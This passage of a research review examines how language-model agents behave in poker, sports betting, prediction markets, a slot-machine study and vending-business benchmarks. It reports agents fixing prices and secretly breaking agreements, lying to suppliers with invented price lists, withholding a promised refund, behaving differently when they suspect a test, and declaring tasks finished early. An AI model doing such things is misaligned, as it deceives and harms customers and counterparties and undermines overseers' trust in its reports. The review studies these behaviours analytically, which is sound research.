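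GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and was the only model with a winning record against every opponent. OpenAI's o3 won 29.7 and Grok 4 won 27.1. GPT-5.2 won at about three times the rate Libratus did, but against much weaker opponents. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, when folding every hand would have lost it no more than 75.

Grok 4 beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so it made most of its profit from the weak ones. When an opponent opened with a raise, it re-raised 57% of the time, far more often than any other model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this worked mainly by exploiting weaker players. But a model that was equally aggressive toward everyone could get the same result, and they report no direct measure of whether models adapted to their opponents. The test also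 can't show whether models would exploit opponents without being told to, because the researchers prompted them to play an equilibrium strategy and depart from it to exploit an opponent's tendencies.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) put six language models at poker tables with two simple programs, one that went all-in whenever it could and one that folded whenever it could. All six models made a profit over 1,000 hands, and about 99% of their winnings came from the all-in program. They folded 80% to 90% of their hands, more than they did without that program at the table. The extra folding could be adaptation, but folding a weak hand is also the normal response to a very large bet. Stronger evidence of adaptation would be models calling with weaker and weaker hands as they learned that the program went all-in regardless of its cards.

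*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested several earlier OpenAI models at Liar's Poker, a bidding game about hidden digits. It reports that they played deterministically, failed to use the game's history, and did worse than a program trained for the game. That program could not adapt during play either, so the models' failure to adapt does not by itself explain why they did worse.

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) let seven models keep notes on opponents they knew only by alias. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips over 50 tournaments of 20 hands. Grok 4 finished second but had the highest score for reading opponents, 0.46 out of 1. Half of this score measures how much a model changes its play between opponents, and the other half is a rating of its written reasoning by other language models. A perfect score would require a model never to take the same action against two different opponents,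 so 0.46 is better than it looks.

In a separate experiment, Singla and colleagues gave three models a summary of an earlier tournament and compared their results with those they got when starting with an empty notebook. With the summary, GPT-5.4's result was about 115 chips a session higher, while Kimi K2's was 109 lower and Claude's 43 lower. None of these differences was statistically significant, with only ten sessions in each condition. If the summary did hurt Kimi K2, the model would resemble a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps playing paper after the rival has stopped favouring rock.

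*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models study opponents without being asked. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands against one another in each of 20 sessions. In half the sessions, the agents could keep a memory file between hands. Those agents wrote increasingly detailed notes about their opponents, often within 20 hands, and some acted on them. One wrote that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" (the third betting round), then raised three times with a weak hand until Doyle folded. Among agents given poker advice, those with a file followed a standard chart of opening moves 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without one.

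Lin and Hou conclude that this behaviour emerged without prompting, but their description of the method casts doubt on that, because the agents that received no poker advice were still told to play poker and "track opponents". The researchers also graded opponent models by reading the agents' memory files. Some agents were forbidden to create these files, so their scores of zero are weak evidence that they ignored their rivals. The difference in opening moves is better evidence that the files affected play, but it doesn't show that the notes were right. The agents labelled their opponents correctly only 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few lasting differences between them.

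A cleaner experiment would tell an agent only to win chips, then compare how it plays against opponents that make a known error with how it plays against opponents that don't. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) has agents play a single very strong poker program, which measures their general skill well but gives them few errors to exploit.

### Guaranteed or expected winnings

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told the models to maximise their expected winnings because they thought models might otherwise reasonably play "conservatively to protect their bankroll" or try to be entertaining. An instruction to "win chips" does not settle how to play. A player could aim for the best result it can guarantee against any opponent, which calls for an equilibrium strategy and no knowledge of who is playing. It could also aim to win as much as possible on average from its actual opponents, in which case it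 can gain by exploiting their mistakes.

Even then, the best strategy depends on what the player believes about the rival. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who is 60% sure that the rival favours rock, and fears a perfect opponent otherwise, should play the equilibrium strategy, but at 95% the same player with the same goal should always play paper. An agent that ignores its rivals may therefore still be fully pursuing its goal, because it expects them to be strong or quick to adapt.

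The betting agent can't earn a steady profit the way the equilibrium player does. Because of the takeout, an agent told to secure the best guaranteed result would keep its $1,000 and never bet. If it were told to make the money grow instead, it would have to look for bets where the crowd has misjudged the odds.

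## Language models told to make money by betting

Several research groups have given language models a bankroll and told them to make money, which is almost exactly the betting agent's task. Most of the models lost money. An agent with nothing at stake might lose because it doesn't really try to win, or because it tries and bets badly. It would behave differently in each case, and the researchers recorded the models' behaviour in some detail.

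### A season of football bets

Grady and colleagues built KellyBench around the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. Each run started with £220 and covered 120 matchdays. On each matchday, the agent saw the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds from shortly before kick-off. It could bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then received the results and new statistics. It could write and run its own programs, and it had files of match results back to 1993 and odds back to 2002.

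These bets are placed with a bookmaker rather than in a pool, but the bookmaker's margin works like a takeout. On the opening day, a £1 bet returned £8 if Burnley beat Manchester City, £5.50 for a draw and £1.33 if City won. Dividing 1 by each figure gives implied chances of 12.5%, 18.2% and 75.2%, which add up to 105.9%. The excess over 100% is the margin. Grady and colleagues put it at about 5.3% for the odds they used.

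The score for a run was

score = log(final bankroll / starting bankroll),

which is Kelly's growth rate added up over the season. Losing half the bankroll costs as much as doubling it earns. Five models each played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Expert rating of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 22.3% |
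| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 12.7% |

The ratings come from a 52-point list of good practice that Grady and colleagues drew up with people who had worked at betting funds. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. For the bets they placed, all five models' probability estimates were less accurate than those implied by the odds. The ranking of the models is less certain than the losses, because every run used the same season and the difference between the top two models was not statistically significant.

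### Plans that never reached the bets

Nearly every model discussed Kelly's staking rule in its reasoning, but nine runs bet without using it or any other principled rule. Seven wrote code for Kelly's rule but never ran it. In one of these, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but it kept making formatting errors in its tool requests and never added the function to its betting routine. The run ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. GPT-5.4 also reasoned at length about Kelly's rule but then staked simple percentages of its bankroll.

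Some agents lost track of where they were in the season. In eight runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended, and in one run, Kimi did so 39 times as its bankroll fell from £220 to £40.

Grady and colleagues also sorted the runs by how much they changed their methods during the season. Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive ones 49.6% and static ones 70.0%. Adapting may not explain the gap, because the fully adaptive runs they describe came from GPT-5.4 and Claude, which could have done better for other reasons. Claude's most profitable run changed nothing after the season began. Gemini's runs allow a comparison within one model, though only one of them retrained its prediction program on new results. That run made 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average.

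### Missing motivation or missing skill

The agents did more work than would be expected if they lacked motivation. In a typical run, an agent made between 500 and 1,000 tool requests, and in one run GPT-5.4 made about 160 before placing its first bet. Persistence was sometimes the problem. In another run, Kimi sent the same broken command about 50 times in a row, and a threat of deletion would not have helped it identify what was wrong with the command.

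The designers worried that agents would sit out instead of working on their predictions, so they required at least one bet every matchday. But an agent with no edge serves the goal best by not betting. In the GPT-5.4 run that had involved such careful preparation, the agent found that its predictions were slightly less accurate than the odds. It then bet a penny, close to the minimum, on 60% of matchdays. Someone looking only at its stakes might think it had stopped caring about the result. Because of the rule, we also can't see how many other agents would have abstained, or whether they would have had a good reason.

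Grady and colleagues also told the agents that they would be banned from betting and lose their bankroll if they did not follow a rules-based strategy. This threat was meant to stop models from betting on results they remembered from training. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that City had won the opening match 3–0 but followed its statistical model instead. This suggests that the agent was trying to increase its bankroll within the limits of its instructions, though the threat also gave it a financial reason to comply. The runs can't show whether pressure improves betting, because all of them included the threat, and it penalized cheating rather than losing.

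In a better test of skill, three more Claude runs received the experts' list. Their ratings rose to 55.0%, and their average return was −0.7%. The list described better methods but added no stakes, so if the improvement is real, missing skill accounts for at least part of the original losses. Three runs are too few to be sure, since returns in the original five ranged from −44.7% to +21.5%. Neither giving Claude more than 30 research papers nor moving it to a different agent program helped.

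The best evidence for weak motivation is what agents left undone, which in a person would suggest not caring about winning. Claude did not read all the papers thoroughly. Almost every run ignored the detailed player statistics. GLM-5 correctly attributed its losses, in three documents it wrote, to faults such as a fixed 25% chance of a draw, but did not fix them. One Gemini run settled on a strategy on the second matchday and never revisited it.

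Yet GLM-5 had already done the harder work of finding the faults, and in another run it retrained its program after every matchday. This behavior looks more like losing track of a long task than indifference to the outcome. A stake might have made some agents check more often, though nobody tested that here, but it would not have made their probability estimates more accurate.

The comparisons with people and with simple programs also point to skill. Dixon and Coles's 1997 statistical model, which has no desires, lost 15.4%, beating three of the five language models. A deep-learning researcher new to betting lost 4.3% after a week's work. Someone with two years' experience of modelling football made 5.1%, after trying about 260 features of the data and keeping fewer than 10. That person placed only 39 bets, and the model used for those bets implied a 38% chance of losing money overall. Both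 people presumably wanted to do well, but only the one with relevant experience made a profit.

A run with a model like GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000, several times the £220 it was betting with. The agents did not have to pay for their runs. If they had, they should have concluded that almost any research into football was a waste of money.

### Newer models at the 2026 World Cup

The newest models in any of these betting studies did better, though mostly because they agreed with the market. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four of them on all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, every model searched the web, gave its probabilities and could bet up to $100 of pretend money. The models could not remember the results because the matches had not been played yet.

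The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Before Brazil played Norway, one model gave Brazil a 55% chance, a draw 25% and Norway 20%. Norway won, so the forecast scored 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.80², or about 1.0. If Brazil had won, it would have scored about 0.3.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Bets placed | Return | Share of bets against the market's favourite |
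|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 104 | +10.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 55 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 103 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 73 | −18.1% | 58% |
| Betting odds | 0.4688 | none | none | none |

No model's forecasts were more accurate than the odds, and all four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Three of them made a profit, but that doesn't show they had found an edge, because favourites won more often than their odds implied. A bettor who put $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of about 10%.

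Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast and then bet against the market's favourite more often than not, losing 24% on those bets. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident. This can make sense, because a bettor should back an unlikely result if the odds are generous enough. Claude was looking for such bets, as an agent told to make money should, but its probability estimates weren't good enough to find them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also lost money when they bet against favourites. Grok made a profit on its bets against favourites, but it placed only five.

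The study's reply format asked for a pick and a stake, but models could stake nothing. GPT-5.5 declined to bet on 49 matches, while Grok bet on every one. The four models placed 335 bets with play money, which is hard to explain if agents need something at stake before they will bet. On the evidence of this study, models from mid-2026 could match a betting market's forecasts but not improve on them, so they had no advantage over the odds.

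### Trading with real money

Pretend money might matter less to an agent than real money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, for 57 days at the start of 2026. The prompts told the models to maximise profit. Each model could trade every 15 to 45 minutes, search the web and keep notes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money.

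Zhang and colleagues write that their test "creates natural selection pressure" because accurate models profit and inaccurate ones lose. But nobody copied the winners or dropped the losers, so this was not selection in the sense used here. The models also had no intrinsic stake, because the money they lost belonged to someone else.

Models that did more research did not get better results, though a sample of only six models is weak evidence. One possible reason is that between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets on Kalshi were about the weather, and more searching may add little to a good forecast of tomorrow's temperature. If so, pressure to search harder would have raised an agent's costs more than its profits.

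A test version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after almost four weeks. A few days later, it lost 9% of its account in one session when several related bets failed together. It finished the 57 days down 20.0%. Ten bets on the same spell of weather can all lose at once, so an agent that sizes each bet as if it were independent greatly underestimates its total risk.

The same six models traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks, choosing from all the markets on the exchange. They lost only 1.1% on average, though one made no trades. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models had chosen better bets or the prices were easier to beat. In a separate three-day trial with pretend money, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi and 76 on Polymarket. An agent with the same goal can be inactive on one exchange and active on another, so inactivity alone is poor evidence that it lacks motivation.

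*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from two other tests. In PolyBench, which used live market data, most models lost money once the simulation included realistic trading conditions. In Prophet Arena, leading models gave probabilities about as good as the market's but did not break even.

Wang and colleagues applied different betting rules to one set of an agent's Polymarket forecasts to find out what caused the gains and losses.

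| Rule | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stake $10 on every forecast that looks profitable | 58 | −10.7% |
| Make the same bets, but stake more where the claimed edge is larger | 58 | −55.5% |
| Drop unreliable forecasts and stake $10 on the rest | 42 | −4.7% |
| Drop unreliable forecasts and stake a quarter of the Kelly amount | 42 | +15.9% |

The second rule did worst because the forecasts with the largest apparent edges were often badly wrong. When a forecast differs greatly from the market odds, the error is often in the forecast, though sometimes it is in the odds. On KellyBench's opening day, a program that Claude had written gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating City, while the odds implied 12.5%. By the program's estimate, a bet on Burnley would return an average of £3.21 for every £1 staked. Claude staked £28 on the match, mostly on Burnley, and lost all of it.

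The sample of trades is small, and Wang and colleagues call their results preliminary. Still, their fixed rules turned a loss into a profit by blocking some of the agent's bets, without changing the forecasts or giving the agent a reason to try harder.

In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) also found that the program around a model matters. They had several models trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies for two months, using four different agent programs. Changing the program affected the results more than changing the model did. But a different program doesn't always improve results, since Claude gained nothing from one in KellyBench.

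An agent can also lose money by trading too often. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) told a small older model, GPT-4.1 nano, to "maximize profit" and to trade only when it saw a clear edge. Over four replayed events, it traded 2,077 contracts and lost 2.8% of its money. A program that traded at random traded 83 contracts and lost 0.1%. The model chose its trades slightly better, losing about 5 cents per contract compared with the random program's 6, but it lost far more overall because it made so many trades. A simple rule that bought after unusual falls in price and sold after unusual rises made 1.7%.

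### What a target does to a gambler

A goal can also make an agent bet worse. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six smaller models $100 and a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar staked returned 90 cents on average. The models could stop at any time, and not playing would have kept the most money on average.

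When every bet had to be $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model. Part of this difference comes from the larger bets, so the researchers also compared fixed and chosen bets with the same maximum. The three models tested still went bankrupt more often, on average, when they could choose their bets. Models that could choose also tended to bet a larger share of their balance after a loss.

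In a related game, the models chose between leaving and three gambles that all lost money on average. Lee and colleagues varied the instructions:

| Instruction | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| No added goal, or "maximise the final balance" | about 19% |
| Choose your own target balance, with or without "maximise" | about 36% |

Telling the models to maximise their balance, which is close to telling the betting agent "make this grow", made no difference by itself. Asking them to set their own targets nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate and led them to choose the most variable gamble more often.

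A target can make large bets sensible even in a losing game, just as the need for 10 units of food can make a gamble sensible for a bird. Suppose a player at the slot machine wants to turn $100 into $200. A single $50 bet will do this 30% of the time, while betting $5 at a time will do it only about 11% of the time, because the expected losses add up over many bets.

This explains why a target might encourage variable gambles, but not everything the models did. A player with a fixed target should stop on reaching it. The models that set their own targets, however, raised them during play in almost half of all games, so they were not following a consistent plan to reach a particular sum.

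Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for patterns of behaviour and don't claim that the models feel craving. In two of the models, they recorded internal activity during bold and cautious bets, calculated the average difference, and added that difference back while the model was deciding. This made the model stake a larger share of its balance, and removing the same pattern made it stake less. Like the light that made well-fed mice eat, the intervention changed the models' behaviour without changing what they stood to gain or lose.

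The models in this study are small or old, so the bankruptcy rates may not apply to current ones. The comparison between instructions is more useful, because it shows that an owner who tries to make an agent more driven by telling it to set itself an ambitious target may get more bankruptcies and no extra profit. When Lee and colleagues explicitly told models to maximise expected value, letting them bet freely caused fewer extra bankruptcies.

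### Looking for other bettors' errors

Some KellyBench agents searched past odds for mistakes they could profit from. One Claude run found that backing draws would have earned 15.4% in earlier seasons if it had bet only when it expected to get back at least £1.20 for every £1 staked. It then placed only ten bets on draws all season. A GLM-5 run found a strategy that would have made 2.6% on past matches, but it never tested the strategy on matches it had not used to find it. Grady and colleagues describe finding an edge over the market as part of the task, so these searches are not clear cases of agents devising a strategy that nobody had suggested.

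In one run, Claude used the bookmakers' odds as information, as Benter had done. After the loss on Burnley, it worked out that its program relied too heavily on how often home teams win. It built a new program that combined a model of goals with the odds, and recovered from £135 to £219.

More often, the agents made the same errors they could have looked for in other bettors. In 22 of the 25 runs, they consistently misjudged draws or longshots. In one Kimi run, the agent estimated a 233% profit from backing Sheffield United, then bottom of the league, because it relied on the club's win rate over three decades. Bettors who overrate outsiders like this contribute to the favourite-longshot bias instead of exploiting it.

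None of these studies documents an agent that studied other bettors or traders without being told to, but the agents had little opportunity to do so. In KellyBench they could see odds but not who had bet or how much. In Prediction Arena they had tools for trading, web search, notes and finding markets, but none meant for examining other traders' records. Arora and Malpani instructed the model to compare prices with its own probabilities, and their replay of past trading could not show how rivals would react. A fair test would be to put records of rivals' bets among the agent's files and check whether it opens them unprompted.

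The rivals in such a test might themselves be language models, and models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of one small model trade on the answers to factual questions. They measured the correlation between the copies' errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the copies always go wrong together. For N bettors, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

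N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The correlation between copies, ρ, was about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. The market of ten copies was no more accurate than one copy working alone.

Much of the correlation (ρ) came from training the models on which answers people prefer. In one family, this training raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Models from different families had a ρ of about 0.40, so mixing families helped. The questions were about common misconceptions, so shared errors may have been more frequent than they would be in sport.

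The World Cup forecasts are weaker evidence of shared errors. The four models agreed on most matches, but their probabilities followed the odds very closely, so they may have agreed mainly because they had read the same odds.

If AI bettors shared the same errors, someone who identified those errors could profit by betting against them. Suppose ten agents running on the same model each bet $100 on a two-runner race, in a pool from which the operator takes no cut, and split their money according to their estimated probabilities. The model gives the outsider a 30% chance when the true figure is 20%. The favourite then has 70% of the money and an 80% chance of winning, so a small bet on it returns an average of $1.14 per dollar. If the agents' errors were independent, some would overrate the outsider and others would underrate it, so the odds would be closer to the true probabilities.

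Begin and colleagues note that adversaries could exploit such blind spots. But an eleventh agent running on the same model would probably also give the outsider a 30% chance, so the odds would look correct to it. It could still discover the error from past results.

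## AI agents running rival vending machines

Unlike bettors in a pool, who seldom know who they are up against and can't negotiate with them, owners of neighbouring shops can write to each other, make deals and break them. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) used a simulated vending business to test whether language models could keep a simple job going for a long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong, for example because it forgot its orders. *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, and its Arena adds competitors.

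### The business and its instructions

A model starts with $500 and runs one machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches online for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds.

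The location charges $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. This survival pressure is mild because the starting money would cover 250 days of fees without any sales. An agent risks closure mainly by spending its money on stock it can't sell. The rule applies in every run described below. But a closed business earns nothing, so an agent pursuing only a large balance would avoid closure anyway.

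Andon Labs tells the agent that its "primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance" over the year, and that nothing else will count. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a stronger line, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", and presents it as the only instruction. The full prompt is much longer and includes advice to buy popular products from wholesalers and, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a warning that output costs $100 per million tokens (word fragments).

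In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another under human names and trade goods, but each gets its own score. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an Arena prompt under which all but "the most profitable agents" would be shut down after a year. In those games, at least, the survival pressure was much more direct than a daily fee. The threat of shutdown also gave agents a reason to finish ahead of their rivals, which a goal of maximising their own balance does not provide.

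### What the models earned

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models that each ran a vending business alone six times and then competed against each other in four Arena games. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did not play in those games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | |
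| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Competition reduced GPT-6 Sol's balance by 27%, Grok 4.7's by 25% and Opus 5.5's by 12%. GPT-6 Sol still won three of the four games.

### Price agreements

In an earlier set of games, published in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol faced Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, says all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

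Simple arithmetic shows why an agent whose goal is to make money could both propose such a deal and break it. Suppose the three machines sell a total of 90 bottles a day, customers always buy from the cheapest machine, and machines with equal prices share the customers equally.

| Prices | Daily profit of the first machine | Daily profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
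| The first charges $2.14, the rivals $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| All charge $1.51 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

If the rivals start a lasting price war the day after a betrayal, the first machine will have made $58.20 after three days, compared with $58.50 if it had kept the agreement, and the shortfall grows every day after that. An agent trying to maximise its balance should therefore keep the deal if it expects quick and lasting retaliation. But the betrayal leaves it permanently $57.60 ahead of both rivals, so an agent that expects only the most profitable business to survive should break the deal.

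Hiding a betrayal delays retaliation. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 without telling it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Despite breaking the most agreements, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran the business alone.

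### Supplying a rival

Some agents treated competitors as customers. Claude World reports that in games from early 2026, when GPT-5.2 ran short of stock, Claude Opus 4.6 charged it more for supplies. Opus 5 set up a wholesale business without being asked. According to TechFeed, it offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) includes the reasoning behind a similar plan. Claude Fable 5 saw a chance to profit while "locking [a rival] into a dependent relationship" in which it controlled the rival's supplies. This is closer to studying rival bettors than anything the betting agents did, because Fable 5 noticed a particular competitor's weakness and looked for a way to use it. The poker programs that model their opponents do something similar, but their designers built them to do it.

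### The same goal, different conduct

Models with the same goal have treated their rivals very differently. In five Arena games between Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Andon Labs found that only Fable 5, which finished last of the three, proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 had more chances to propose a deal because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

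Two versions of Claude differed even more. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5, by Andon Labs' count, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The two had different opponents, and a model can only join an agreement if another is willing, but that can't explain thirty refusals, which are more likely due to training. Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5 when running the business alone. Refusing to collude can't explain that difference, because there was nobody to collude with.

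In examples from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 refused to collude because it was risky, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused on ethical grounds. An agent that refuses because of the risk might agree once the risk is gone. An agent's stated principles also don't reliably predict what it will do. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, and then moved toward it anyway.

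The reasons the models gave for misconduct were mostly about money. Fable 5 wrote of one deal, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant". TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then withheld it because "every dollar matters". Neither model mentioned staying in business. These excerpts give no sign that fear of closure was behind the choices, though they are only a selection, and a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced it.

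### Instructed, hinted at or left open

A strategy is instructed if the prompt names it, and hinted at if the prompt suggests it without naming it. Otherwise it is open, and the agent has to work it out from the goal or recall it from its training.

| Strategy | What the prompt contributes |
|---|---|
| Buying from wholesalers | Instructs it |
| Watching competitors | Hints at it, by announcing a competition |
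| Fixing prices or lying to suppliers | Leaves it open, though "whatever it takes" hints that usual limits may not apply |
| Making a rival depend on one's supplies | Leaves it open, with the same hint about limits |

An agent told to "do whatever it takes" has a hint about how far it may go, but it still has to work out how to make a profit. It has to think of a price agreement or a false quotation and recognize that it would be profitable.

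It is hard to tell whether an agent's false statement to a supplier comes from reasoning or recall. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

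Claiming to have a better offer is an old bargaining trick that surely appeared many times in Opus 5.5's training text. The discount and the resulting list were new, because Opus 5.5 had to calculate them from its own purchases. It probably recalled the general strategy and worked out the details. Likewise, a model that calls its own plan "technically collusion" has recognised a known pattern, but it may still have worked out that the pattern would be profitable here.

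The agents did not need to lie to pursue the goal. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model, and Andon Labs found no instance of it lying. GPT-6 Sol, which came second, lied and also kept goods that suppliers had failed to charge it for.

Some models may also remember the test itself. A report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, that recalled the Vending-Bench paper and how the benchmark sets demand for each product. When a supplier failed or a customer complained, the model suspected it was being tested. It was partly right, since Andon Labs builds such events into the simulation. Despite this knowledge, it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

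A model that detects it is in a simulation may also treat its conduct as harmless. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Petersson, quoted by TechFeed, replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Researchers could test the effect of "do whatever it takes" by giving the same model the same business with two other prompts, one that replaces the phrase with a milder instruction, such as "earn what you can by fair dealing", and one that leaves it out. The version without either phrase matters because "fair dealing" could itself discourage price agreements. If price agreements were just as common without the phrase "do whatever it takes", the goal and the model's training would be enough to explain them.

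One added sentence can greatly change some models' behaviour. In a quick and tentative test on another task, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told models that they were in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A new model might therefore respond to "whatever it takes" differently from the one before it.

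In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. The model's prompt was more mildly worded, with an instruction to "generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This closure rule was stricter than the one in Vending-Bench. The model was older and the customers were real, so a difference in conduct could not be attributed to the wording.

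Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* also changes too many things at once. In this real-money test, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses under rules that required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money in 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

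Every model also runs the business alone, which partly provides a comparison with no rivals. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both lied to suppliers in those solo runs, so neither needed competitors to start lying. To test price agreements, an experimenter would have to keep the rivals but stop their prices from affecting the agent's sales, for example by having customers buy only from the nearest machine. An agent that proposes price agreements because they raise its profits should stop once it learns of this change, while one that is repeating a familiar story about competing shops might continue.

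The Arena's threat of shutdown puts the agent's operation at risk and also makes rank important, so a separate comparison is needed to distinguish the two effects. Researchers could tell one group of agents that only the most profitable will keep running, and another that all will keep running but the most profitable will top a public ranking. If both groups broke their agreements equally often, the wish to finish first would be enough to explain the betrayals.

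## Simulated societies in which agents can run out of energy

The closure rule in the vending games applied to every run, so those results can't show its effect. Other researchers have built small simulated worlds in which an agent needs energy or food to keep acting, and some of them varied the danger or the goal while keeping most other conditions the same. These experiments can help show whether survival pressure makes language-model agents pursue a goal harder or only differently.

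### One energy rule and two goals

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) took energy from five small language models for every token they generated. An agent whose energy reached zero stopped acting until another agent donated some. Each simulated day, the agents recommended actions to one another, and then each chose to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle. The jobs were multiple-choice exam questions. A correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 energy, depending on difficulty, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Each run lasted up to 30 simulated days, and the researchers ran each version five times.

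The cost of a reply was

cost = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size, from 4 for the smallest models to 9 for the largest. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore cost a small model 30 energy and the largest model 45.

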